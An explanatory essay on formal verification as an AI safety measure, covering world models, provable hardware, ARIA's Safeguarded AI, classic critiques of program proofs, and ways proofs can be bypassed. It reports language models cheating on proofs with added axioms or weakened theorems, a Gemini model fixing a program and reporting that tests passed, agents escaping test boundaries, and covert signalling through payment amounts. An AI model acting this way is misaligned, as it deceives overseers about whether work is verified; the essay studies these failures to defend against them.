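| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated attacks that use only inputs and outputs |
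| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Automated attacks that also use internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Covers every input, given unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting with the likeliest failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known measure of what remains after a finite time |
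| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including a formal proof |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier is at Levels 8 to 10. The pump's proof reaches Level 10, and its specification is at Level 3. Its world model also fits Level 3 best, since an expert can audit it but nobody has derived the pump's 10% margin from physics. The payment gate's world model comes close to Level 5, because the gate's theorem holds whatever the shops and the bank do with the money. The theorem is this general only because it covers just the gate's own transfers.

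Most of the difficulties that Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge arise where people, economies or living things are involved. Models learned from data often make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. The ideal statistical remedy, weighing every possible theory by the evidence, usually requires too much computation. Even a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells.

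Specifications are no easier to write, because a measurable stand-in for "harm" may work until a capable system optimises for it, and then no longer match what people meant. The paper formally defines an event as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Someone still has to supply the default and a value for every outcome, and the authors call applying the definition to a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

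Proponents of this view face the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must be acting in a world predictable enough to model. The first reply is sound, but the second establishes less than they need, because a capable AI might predict the world well using a model that no person could audit.

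### Hardware that runs only proved code

The pump's certificate covers only one program, so it would not apply if somebody loaded a different one onto the controller. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose hardware to prevent this. They start from proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s and in which a program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Their "provably compliant hardware" would check that proof and refuse to run any program without a valid one.

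For the pump, people would write the specification, and an AI could write the controller and its proof. A small checker in the hardware would verify the proof once, store the result and let the controller run. Even a hostile AI cannot prove a false theorem, so people would need to understand only the checker and the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the Metamath system that is only 300 lines of Python.

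Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the same rule to laboratory machines, drones, graphics processors and the factories that make them. A "provable contract" is their term for secure hardware that checks each action against a specification, and a "provable meta-contract" sets the rules for changing such contracts, such as a vote. They also expect that the most powerful systems in use would not be neural networks. AI would discover useful algorithms by training networks, and researchers or other AI systems would then convert those algorithms into ordinary code that is easier to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues do not require this conversion, since their framework allows the AI to remain uninterpretable.

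The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events violates it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find that sequence. The argument is reasonable for a finite formal model. However, a property may have a proof that nobody has found, and the theorem does not guarantee that the model matches the physical machine.

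Tegmark and Omohundro include that match in their list of unsolved problems. Engineers would need to bound the errors they make by treating a physical device as a computation. They would also need sensors with provably valid readings and tamper detection proven to catch every physically possible attack. The list also calls for fully automatic verification and for proofs about probabilistic programs. AI has made progress on automating verification since 2023, and language models wrote the PocketFlow proofs, but better proof-writing does not by itself make a sensor's readings trustworthy.

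### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed and first directed. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to limit the risks of other agents. It hoped for guarantees like those of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme's three strands were mathematical tools, machine learning and real applications. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on the applications.

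ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so the abilities he had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million to the mathematical tools. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, though existing projects could finish. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives a further reason: timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

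Dalrymple is now the programme's technical adviser. In January 2026, Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quoted him as saying that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". He thought the next best option was to control and mitigate the damage.

By October 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertises a further £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each new team, and a separate team will try to break what each one builds. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann's list of possible applications still includes water operations, along with energy grids and medical devices.

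ARIA has not reported measured results from a physical system running under the kind of certificate the pump would need. The application it describes in most detail is in pharmaceutical supply chains, where a team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and begun working with industrial partners. Ammann cites an older American programme, HACMS, as evidence that verified systems can withstand attack. HACMS tested verified software on vehicles including a helicopter, but those tests support proofs about software security more than proofs about effects in the world. ARIA dropped the physical applications for reasons other than a failure of certification, so its programme has left the idea largely untested.

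Ammann lists several open questions. Nobody knows how quickly the methods can spread from cybersecurity to other fields, or how much their usefulness depends on the reliability of the AI systems that write the proofs. A regulator who receives a certificate also needs good reason to believe that it belongs to the system being certified. And as AI takes over more of the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. In the pump's certificate, those are the first five rows of the table.

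## The view that proofs of programs promise less than they seem to

Computer scientists were arguing about the value of program proofs long before AI agents existed. According to McCarthy's *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), Alan Turing proved a small program correct in 1948. Thirty years later, three computer scientists pointed out that nobody had yet verified a working system and predicted that nobody would. That prediction was wrong, but several of their other objections apply to agent kernels almost unchanged.

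### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, start from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. After writing a proof, a mathematician explains it to colleagues at a blackboard, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. Readers who like the result restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs. A mistake can come to light at any of these stages, but this can take a long time. Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw in it. In another case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find an error in the other's work. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group's proof supported the Americans.

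De Millo and his coauthors argue that program proofs don't get this kind of scrutiny because they are long and shallow and contain no ideas that a colleague would want to hear about. They imagine a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof. "Nobody is ever going to read it", they write, so anyone who believes the proof does so on blind faith.

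Defenders of verification reply that software checks the proofs, so people don't have to read them. Trustworthy Systems proved most of its results about seL4 in Isabelle, which keeps the code that people have to trust small and allows a separate program to recheck the finished proof. This answers the objection about unread proofs, because people have to read only the policy, the model and the assumptions.

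De Millo and colleagues had considered automation and thought it hopeless. They cited a result presented by Albert Meyer about deciding the truth of formulas in a simple theory. A computer that could decide every formula of up to a thousand bits would have to fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of protons. But an engineer needs to prove only the obligations of one program, and can write that program so that they are easy to prove. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that a verifier would report "NOT VERIFIED" for every real program, but the seL4 team completed its first proof in 2009, and language models wrote the PocketFlow proofs.

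Their contrast between algorithms and production software has held up better. An algorithm's specification is short and may stay the same for centuries, whereas a working system's specification can be as long as the system itself and may change daily. Their extreme example is the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 rates of pay. A rule such as "Never pay out more than 100" is as simple as an algorithm's specification, but a company's actual purchasing rules, with exceptions for departments, suppliers and currencies, are more like the payroll. If an agent kernel enforced all of them, its policy might become as tedious to read as its proof, and mechanical checking would no longer answer the objection.

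They also argued that a proof of one program may not hold for another that differs by a single line. A computer can rerun the checker after every change, but if the old proof no longer works, a person or an AI has to repair it.

The paper still provokes strong reactions. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that Harry Lewis was including it in a book of 46 classic papers, and that a colleague of Lewis had accused it of "polemical overreach". Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), says that the paper set computer science back by decades, but gives no evidence for this. Ammann says that verifying software has been highly labour-intensive, which is at least as plausible a reason for verification's slow spread.

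### From what people want to what they state

A program is formal but what people want it to do is not, so somebody has to translate between the two informally. De Millo and colleagues regarded this as a logical objection to verification and were surprised to find it controversial. The seL4 team accepts it, and Trustworthy Systems warns that formal proofs establish what people have stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want".

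Even the payment gate shows the difficulty. Its owner wants the agent to spend no more than 100. If the agent spends 100 and a shop refunds 40, the policy in the earlier proof doesn't let it spend another 40, because the policy never reduces *spent*. The owner may have meant to allow this, and no proof checker can determine whether they did.

Ammann replies that most approaches to AI safety face this gap, and that a formal specification at least lets different people inspect exactly what it requires. She contrasts this with Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on a written list of principles and it is unclear how the list affects the model's behavior. Being able to inspect the specification is a real advantage, but only if the person reading it knows what the owner wanted.

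De Millo and colleagues add that checking a program against its specification is useful only if the two were derived independently. In practice, when a program fails, engineers adjust the program to suit the specification or the specification to suit the program. A developer who copied the weak policy "*spent* ≤ 100" from the payment gate's code would also lose this independence. The risk is greater when one language model writes both the program and the specification, because the same misunderstanding may appear in both and the proof will still succeed. It is safer for someone who has not seen the code to write the policy, or at least to review it.

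Confidence in a proof can also do harm. De Millo and colleagues describe a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe that a system cannot fail remove its safeguards, so any failure is massive. The designers of the programming language Euclid made no special provisions for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

Current proposals for AI generally keep the safeguards. Moon and Varshney want a sandbox under their verified layer, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the system to monitor its own assumptions and switch to a backup if one fails. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library and gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, finds this inconsistent. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he calls monitoring an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He overlooks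 that the guarantee is conditional and that monitoring tests the conditions. But his reading is understandable given the word "guaranteed", which another participant in the discussion, who works on these methods, called a misnomer for what is only one of several layers of protection.

### Formal objects and physical machines

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had in fact detected its own signals reflected from the moon. Smith (1985) uses this false alarm in *The Limits of Correctness* to ask what a proof of correctness would have achieved. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but both the program and the specification rest on a simplified model of the world. The designers had not thought of the moon, so the program could have met their specification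 and still raised the alarm.

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, writes in a magazine column that egdaylight quotes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", and that verification can show only that two formal models are consistent. If she is right, few software accidents have causes that proofs address.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, accepts that people can prove things about an algorithm, because it is a logical structure. But he holds that a program is a causal model of that structure, so deduction cannot establish how it will perform. He concludes that verification as a generally applicable and completely reliable way of guaranteeing performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

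*Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal about Fetzer's article, objected that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a short refutation of the claim that verifying programs is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is always true, one step of logic proves that the program meets it. This argument works against the literal claim, but it also shows how little calling a program "verified" guarantees by itself, since a gate that pays out the whole account would meet the same specification.

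Fetzer would find little to dispute in the position of the seL4 team at Trustworthy Systems. The team says that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people have to validate them by means other than proof. If a cosmic ray changes a value in memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply. The team advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead.

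This suggests a more practical answer to Smith and Fetzer. The proof breaks the broad question of whether the system will work into several narrower ones, because once people have written the assumptions down, they can test each one separately. For example, a technician can calibrate the gauge on the village's water tank without knowing anything about the proof.

At Thule, this might have helped, depending on the specification. If the specification had required the alarm to sound only when missiles were approaching, the proof would have needed the premise that only missiles produce such radar echoes, and a reviewer who saw that premise might have thought of the moon. If the specification had mentioned only radar signals, the proof would have succeeded without that premise, so nobody would have had it to test. Similarly, the proof for the payment gate succeeds even if nobody has thought of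 the credit card saved in the owner's browser.

### How much of the world a proof needs

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, applies this kind of scepticism to Tegmark and Omohundro and to Dalrymple and colleagues. He does not dispute that proofs work for software. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the resulting guarantee covered only faults in the code, not the descent or a transistor failure. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so verification could remove at most about that share.

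He argues that proofs about the world would need far more detailed models than anyone can build. His main example is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. He thinks predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need a starting state. Google's researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

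Ammann replies that these figures concern exact prediction, which a guarantee does not need. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 on a temperature can be correct without predicting the temperature itself. In formal methods, such a model is called a sound overapproximation, which allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. The pump's certificate works this way, using a range for the village's water use without modeling any household.

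For viruses, Ammann suggests comparing every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, it cannot infect a person. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It takes far less computation than simulating a body, but it checks only whether a virus can enter a cell. Dickson also mentions DNA that someone inserts into a cell with gene-editing tools, which does not need to get in by itself.

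In his comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never meant the machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board, for example, would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would establish that the machine makes nothing else. This is much more achievable, because it replaces a claim about human bodies with a boundary property, like PocketFlow's list of approved tools. The board would then have to judge harm by ordinary scientific means.

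A sound overapproximation can still be too wide to be useful. Suppose the water company allows for burst mains and assumes an outflow of up to 400 cubic metres an hour. This assumption is safer, but the pump might deliver only 135 at full power, so the tank could lose 265 an hour and no controller could keep it above the minimum. Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful bounds are feasible for the systems that matter. The pump example shows that they are feasible for simple equipment, but not how far that extends to more complex systems.

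Dickson's claim that defenders promise failure rates of 0% is less convincing. Martinez Suñé and Ammann both point out that the framework allows probabilistic guarantees, such as a proof that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating. His point still holds in part, because such a bound is only as good as the estimates that go into it, as with the pump's 92% chance of a safe year.

Ammann also limits the approach to fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She thinks it unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and so concedes Dickson's example of a chatbot proved never to misinform. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates use well-understood, closed systems to argue that the method is feasible, but advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for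 a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the framework was less than a year old.

ARIA's turn to cybersecurity has not settled the matter. Dickson had recommended continuing to verify code, including the software that power plants and water treatment depend on, so the two sides are now closer in practice than they appear from their arguments.

### What is different about AI agents

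Most of these objections would apply equally to a payroll program or a missile-warning system, but a few arise only in systems that contain an AI.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Simplifying the arithmetic does not help, because a proof that treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact may not hold for the real model. Ammann, Omohundro, Moon and Varshney largely agree, so they put the proof outside the model. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people can avoid the problem by building verified tools instead of general agents, because someone will turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and carrying out the answer. If he is right about this, agent kernels become more necessary.

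Unlike the moon in the radar case, an agent may also look for the gap between the model and the world. Omohundro takes this as a reason for proofs, since powerful AI systems are likely to find any flaw that remains. That is a good argument for verifying the software, but an agent's search for flaws also makes untested assumptions more dangerous. The water company's estimate of how often its world model fails would come from tanks that nobody was trying to empty, so it might not hold for an agent that was trying to empty them.

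An agent can also do harm through its choice among permitted actions. For example, the payment gate lets it pay any amount within the limit, so it could encode a message to someone in the amounts it pays. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. This would work better for mathematical problems than for shopping, where many purchases would be acceptable. A commenter asked her what fraction of economically valuable work could meet this requirement.

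Finally, many people use AI through a service that runs on somebody else's computers. Dickson points out that a user who receives a proof about such a system cannot tell whether the proof describes the program the service is running. He thinks only continuous physical inspection would establish this, and that AI companies are unlikely to allow it. Ammann's answer is attestation, in which the hardware provides signed evidence of which code a machine has loaded. She accepts that users would also need to know that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

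## Can a proof obligation be skipped?

Developers have to enforce proof obligations twice. Before release, somebody has to prove the theorem about the code, such as the payment gate's two obligations. While the system runs, every action has to pass the check that the theorem describes, such as the comparison of *r* with 100 − *spent*. A payment can still bypass a gate that has been proved correct, and an unproved gate may have the 8-bit fault even if every payment goes through it.

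Language models now write many of the proofs. The guide to Verus, a verification tool for Rust programs, warns that models sometimes "cheat" to make a proof pass, especially on difficult tasks.

### Passing the build without a proof

A build passes when the tools report no errors. There are several ways to get that result without proving the intended theorem:

| Shortcut | Example in the payment gate | Usual check |
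|---|---|---|
| Placeholder for a missing proof | The step obligation has a note in place of its proof | List everything the finished theorem assumes |
| Added axiom | "Assume that *spent* + *r* is at most 100" | Compare that list with a short approved one |
| Unproved external procedure | The bank's transfer code comes with an untested promise to send exactly *r* | Find every such procedure and test it |
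| Weakened theorem | The theorem covers only requests of 10 or less | Compare the theorem with a fixed copy |
| Specification true of any program | "Every payment in the log is within the limit", when the gate never writes to the log | Break the program or its proof on purpose and see whether the verifier objects |

Proof assistants provide placeholders so that people writing long proofs can leave gaps and fill them later. The placeholder is *sorry* in Lean and *Admitted* in Rocq. Lean's editor shows a blue double check mark next to a theorem it has accepted. According to Lean's reference manual, the mark appears even when the theorem relies on a lemma that has a gap. However, Lean turns each gap into an axiom, and a command lists all the axioms behind a theorem. For a finished proof, the list should contain nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Any other entry indicates a gap, an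 axiom that somebody added, or a calculation that Lean's compiler performed and the proof checker did not verify.

The listing does not show a theorem that has been removed. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a program that lets a language model attempt a Rocq proof up to 30 times. The program rejects any attempt that ends in *Admitted* and any file from which the model has dropped a lemma it had to prove.

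*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) gives an example of an added assumption. A function had to return true exactly when every number in a list was below a threshold. The code went through the list and returned false if it found a number that was too large. At the end, the model needed to prove that all the numbers were below the threshold, but it instructed Verus to assume this instead. The code looks correct, so tests would probably not have exposed the missing proof. An even shorter trick is to assume a contradiction, because every statement follows from one. The paper's remedy is to find every assumption in the model's input and output and reject any that the model added.

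Developers cannot ban all axioms, because without axioms to describe unchanged code, a fix of a few lines might require a proof about the whole program. *SWE-Proof* (2026) is a benchmark that asks AI models to fix realistic software problems and prove the fixes correct. It models only the new or changed code and describes the unchanged functions with axioms that allow at least everything those functions can do. A reviewer has to approve each axiom, which is practical only if there are few of them.

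External procedures raise the same problem. An agent kernel has to call code that nobody has verified, such as a bank's software library. Verus lets a developer write a specification for such a procedure and skip its body. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* cautions that a wrong specification can subvert the tool's guarantees. Suppose the gate's transfer procedure is specified to send exactly *r*, but sends the money again if the bank is slow to reply. A request for 60 could then cost the owner 120, and the theorem about the gate would still pass verification. The agent in Moon and Varshney's proof is also a procedure without a body, but it is harmless because the proof assumes nothing about which action it returns.

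Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* lists the keywords that introduce assumptions, so a script can find them. Dafny has similar markers for axioms, external code and procedures it should not verify. But finding an assumption does not show whether it is true. In the documentation for HAMR, a tool set for embedded systems, *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts* notes that only testing runs the external code.

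### Comparing the theorem with a fixed copy

A list of axioms shows what a proof assumes, but not which theorem it proves. A model that cannot prove the intended theorem may change it. The simplest way is to add a precondition, a condition that must already be true when a procedure starts. If the payment gate's procedure had the precondition that *r* is at most 100 − *spent*, the proof would be easy even if the gate checked nothing. The agent, which calls the procedure, would then be responsible for staying within the limit.

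The remedy is to keep the theorem where the model cannot edit it. *Comparator*, a tool for judging Lean proofs, works with two files. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file and leaves a placeholder for the proof. The model submits a file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox and then confirms that:

- everything used in the statement has the same definition in both files;
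- the proof uses only permitted axioms;
- Lean's proof checker accepts the proof.

Comparator has to check definitions as well as statements, because a submitted proof could keep the statement "the total never exceeds the limit" and redefine the limit as 1,000. Lean's manual treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommends Comparator for high-risk uses, including work with unaligned AI. Comparator can also run a second, independently written proof checker in case the usual one has a fault.

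Comparator depends on the trusted file being right. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, one participant suggested generating such files automatically, and another replied that doing this from an AI's output would be "an easy trap". Comparator's documentation also warns about challenges that leave a definition open. For example, a challenge might ask for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, expecting "true" or "false". A submission can define the statement as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator accepts this, so the documentation requires an additional reviewer for such challenges. *SafeVerify*, another comparison tool for Lean, does not detect external code or replaced implementations, and its documentation suggests searching the source files for them.

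Researchers who test models on verified programming use the same safeguard. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models receive a formal specification and have to write both the code and the proof. The benchmark locks the specifications against edits and scans each answer for known ways to bypass the checker.

Even if the theorem is fixed, a model can prove it about a different program. The LessWrong essay *Lies, damned lies, and proofs* (2026) describes how an early version of Gemini was asked to write tests for a deliberately flawed sorting program. The model corrected the program while writing the tests, ran them on the corrected version and reported that they passed. The essay predicts that models will do the same with proofs when they find a program too complex, proving a simpler one correct instead. The Verus guide recommends comparing both the executable code and the specification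 with the original.

The essay also warns about proofs that are trivial by accident. For example, a proof that a translation from Python into Lean preserves a program's meaning might assume that the program eventually stops. Such a proof would be nearly useless for a program that might run forever. ACL2, an older proof assistant, lets users vouch for arbitrary code, and the essay mentions a "proof" made this way that 1 + 1 = 3. The essay concludes that we should expect models to prove falsehoods, since they already lie in other ways.

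Several readers accepted these examples but thought the essay too harsh on proof assistants. One argued that Lean's weaknesses come from a lack of effort to harden it, not from any fundamental difficulty. This reader writes the main theorems with as little AI help as possible and searches AI-written Lean for code that changes how Lean interprets a statement. They had not yet seen a model try that. Readers also pointed to Comparator as progress, and the essay itself says there is a path forward through better specifications and hardened proof checkers.

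*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues for this division of labour. A person only has to decide whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim, which takes far less work than reading hundreds of pages of argument. But the paper also says that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. With the gate, for example, an owner who might otherwise watch the account could stop because they have a proof of the wrong theorem.

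### Specifications that demand nothing

A fixed theorem is no help if its specification was empty from the start, either because it contradicted itself or because it left out the behaviour that matters. For example, if a procedure requires *r* to be both above 100 and below 50, no request satisfies the condition, so every guarantee about the procedure's result is trivially true.

Dafny's *Proof dependencies* (2023) introduces a way to detect both. The verifier records which parts of a program the proof used. In one example, a procedure searches a sorted list and returns the position of a value, and Dafny finds that the specification allows any number to be returned. The same method would expose the weak policy "*spent* ≤ 100" for the payment gate. The proof of that policy never uses the line that transfers the money, which suggests the policy does not constrain the transfers.

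HAMR's documentation recommends testing the specification itself on concrete cases, because verification can succeed even when the specification is incomplete. For the gate, a tester could check that the policy rejects a step in which 200 leaves the account and *spent* becomes 34.

### How PocketFlow got its specifications

Moon and Varshney needed to guard against empty specifications because language models wrote theirs. They feared in particular that a model would read the code and write a specification that merely described it, which the code would satisfy even if it had faults.

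The pipeline has seven phases. The first two examine the framework's source code and produce a map of the agent's steps and an interface contract, which describes what each step receives and returns. The third writes the specification. In this phase, the model that derives the safety property is given only the contract and a general template for safety properties, not the code. A model is given the code to build the formal description of the program only after the property is fixed. The remaining phases test the specification, run Dafny, classify any failure and repair the proof. The repair phase may change only the proof file, so it cannot fix a failed proof by weakening the property.

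Moon and Varshney argue that, given the contract and the template, the property can contain no further information about the code. This is true, but an earlier phase derived the contract from the code, so a misunderstanding in the contract could still reach the property. The barrier therefore provides only part of the independence that De Millo and colleagues wanted between a program and its specification.

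Before the final run of Dafny, every specification has to pass three tests:

- **Resolution.** Dafny must be able to read the file and match up its types within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity.** The pipeline strips the invariant down to basic conditions on the format of the data and empties the proofs of the lemmas. Dafny must now reject the result. If it accepts a proof with nothing in it, the theorem demands nothing.
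- **Discrimination.** A language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file, and Dafny must reject that too.

The last two tests don't change the main theorem, so they can show that it needs a real proof, but not that it matches what the owner wants.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two agents, once with the barrier and once without. One agent reads files, the task the template was designed for, and its specifications hardly differed between the two runs. Without the barrier, the model added a condition about the recorded history, named the starting step and cited lines of the source code in comments, but it did not produce an empty specification.

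The other agent retrieves documents and passes them to a language model, and the template had no fields for what it does. With the barrier, the model filling in the template used an existing field in place of the missing one, and the safety property still constrained the agent. Without the barrier, the model detected the mismatch and left the field empty. The safety property then covered every item in a list that was always empty, so it was true whatever the agent did. This specification passed all three tests, and Dafny accepted the proof.

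The tests missed the problem because they examine the invariant that the main proof relies on, and the empty property was in the conclusions drawn from it. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety property applies to something that can occur. For the payment gate, this would mean finding at least one run in which money leaves the account.

Four runs on two agents are too few to estimate how often such failures happen. They also give little evidence of whether the barrier achieves its main purpose, since the file-reading agent got a sound specification without it. But one case is enough to show that a specification can pass every automatic test in the pipeline and still guarantee nothing about safety.

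The barrier did at least save tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. The runs without it used 25% to 56% more, because the model had to read the source code while deriving the property.

### Who can release the code

These checks don't help if a developer, or a model with a developer's access, can release code without running them. *TLA-Verus* (2026) describes a way to prevent this when AI agents write the proofs. One agent writes the proof and another reviews it, but neither can add the result to the main version of the code. Only an account run by ordinary scripts can do that, and the scripts add the result only if the checks for cheating pass and the reviewer has accepted that exact version. The agent that writes proofs also cannot edit the specification.

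Nucleus' *Verified Claims*, which documents an open-source agent kernel written in Rust, lists an automatic check for each of the project's main claims. The merge system rejects a change if it breaks a proof, if a proof uses an unapproved axiom or if a placeholder remains. The document also states what each claim does not cover. For instance, the proofs show that mixing secret data with public data always produces secret data, but not that anybody labelled the secret data correctly.

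Whoever controls the scripts can still turn them off, so the scripts, the fixed theorem and the list of approved axioms all belong to the trusted computing base. They are much smaller than the proofs, and a change to any of them is easy to notice. A sensible rule would require a second person to approve any such change, whether a person or an AI agent proposes it.

### Proofs that travel with the code

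In the cases so far, the developer checks the proof before release. Proof-carrying code, on which Tegmark and Omohundro based their proposal for hardware, moves the check to the machine that runs the program. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes a computer that receives a program from a stranger. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, and the stranger proves that the program obeys it and sends the proof with the program. A small checker on the owner's computer runs the program only if it accepts the proof. The program can then run any number of times without further checks.

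A digital signature would show who wrote the program, but as Necula notes, trusted people also make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. The proof is about the program itself, so the owner does not need to know anything about its author.

The owner's computer determines what the stranger has to prove. It reads the program from the last instruction to the first and works out what must be true for each one to be safe. Necula and Lee (1996) illustrate this in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* with an operating-system kernel that lets a user's program access one entry in a table. The entry has a tag at address *a* and a data word at address *a* + 8. The policy lets the program read both words, but write to the data word only if the tag is not zero.

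Suppose the program reads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise writes to the data word. Working backwards gives:

- before the write, the program must have permission to write to *a* + 8;
- before the test of the tag, it must have that permission if the tag is not zero;
- before the read, it must also have permission to read *a*.

The policy grants all of this, so the proof is easy. If the programmer leaves out the test, the condition becomes that the program may read *a* and may always write to *a* + 8. The policy does not imply this, because the tag could be zero, so no valid proof exists.

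This also explains why tampering rarely works. If someone changes the program in transit, the computer derives a different condition and the old proof usually fails. If the proof still succeeds, the changed program also obeys the owner's policy, though it might no longer do what its author intended.

Necula and Lee applied the method to packet filters, small programs that select network messages. Each filter's proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those made safe by other methods. Producing the proofs was harder. Necula and Lee automated it for these filters, which contain no loops, but did not expect full automation in general. Language models have since made proofs easier to produce. The owner still has to trust the policy and the rules of proof that come with it. Appel and Felty (1999) reduced the number of rules the owner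 has to trust by having the stranger prove those for a programming language's data types, which earlier versions had built into the logic.

For an AI agent, the stranger's program could be a script the agent wants to run. An agent booking a trip might submit a script that pays for a flight and a hotel, with a proof that the two together cost no more than the remaining budget. The payment gate alone would also keep the total below 100, but it might pay for the flight and then refuse the hotel. Checking the proof in advance could avoid this, provided the gate reserves the money until the script finishes.

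Tesseract Academy's *The gate you can trust* applies the idea to single actions. Two simulated robots with limited battery share a small warehouse that has a dangerous square. With each proposed move, a robot's controller supplies a certificate that gives the resulting position and contains a claim that it is safe. A 31-line checker recalculates the position, compares it with the certificate and tests it against the safety rules. Across every state the robots can reach, it blocked all 672 unsafe actions and allowed all 504 safe ones, taking 0.36 microseconds per check.

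The certificate adds very little in this case, because the checker calculates the result itself and could apply the rules and block the same unsafe actions without it. The payment gate doesn't need a certificate either, since it can check a payment with a single subtraction. A proof from the agent is useful only when it is much harder to find than to check, as it may be for a long script. The study was an independent project on a very small model, and it provides no machine-checked proof of the checker.

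### Leaving the agent no other route

Several AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 that their agents had reached real systems through misconfigured test boundaries. An agent kernel's own proof does not cover this kind of fault. The relevant requirement is complete mediation, which depends mostly on how engineers set up the deployed system.

The most reliable way to stop an agent from paying without going through the gate is to give only the gate the password to the bank account. Zou and colleagues state the general rule that an agent must not be able to reach models, tools or storage by bypassing the gate. Passwords left in the agent's environment, direct connections to a tool and unguarded paths to a database all break this rule. In their AgentKernel design, the agent's private signing key never leaves the kernel, so the agent can request a signature but cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere.

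They also combine permissions by intersection. An agent may do something only if the developer, the operator and the current context all allow it:

*S*<sub>effective</sub> = *S*<sub>developer</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>operator</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>context</sub>

If the developer permits reading, emailing and paying, the operator permits reading and paying, and the current task calls only for reading, the agent can only read. If the agent's permissions were the union of these lists instead, one mistaken entry in any list would be enough to permit a payment.

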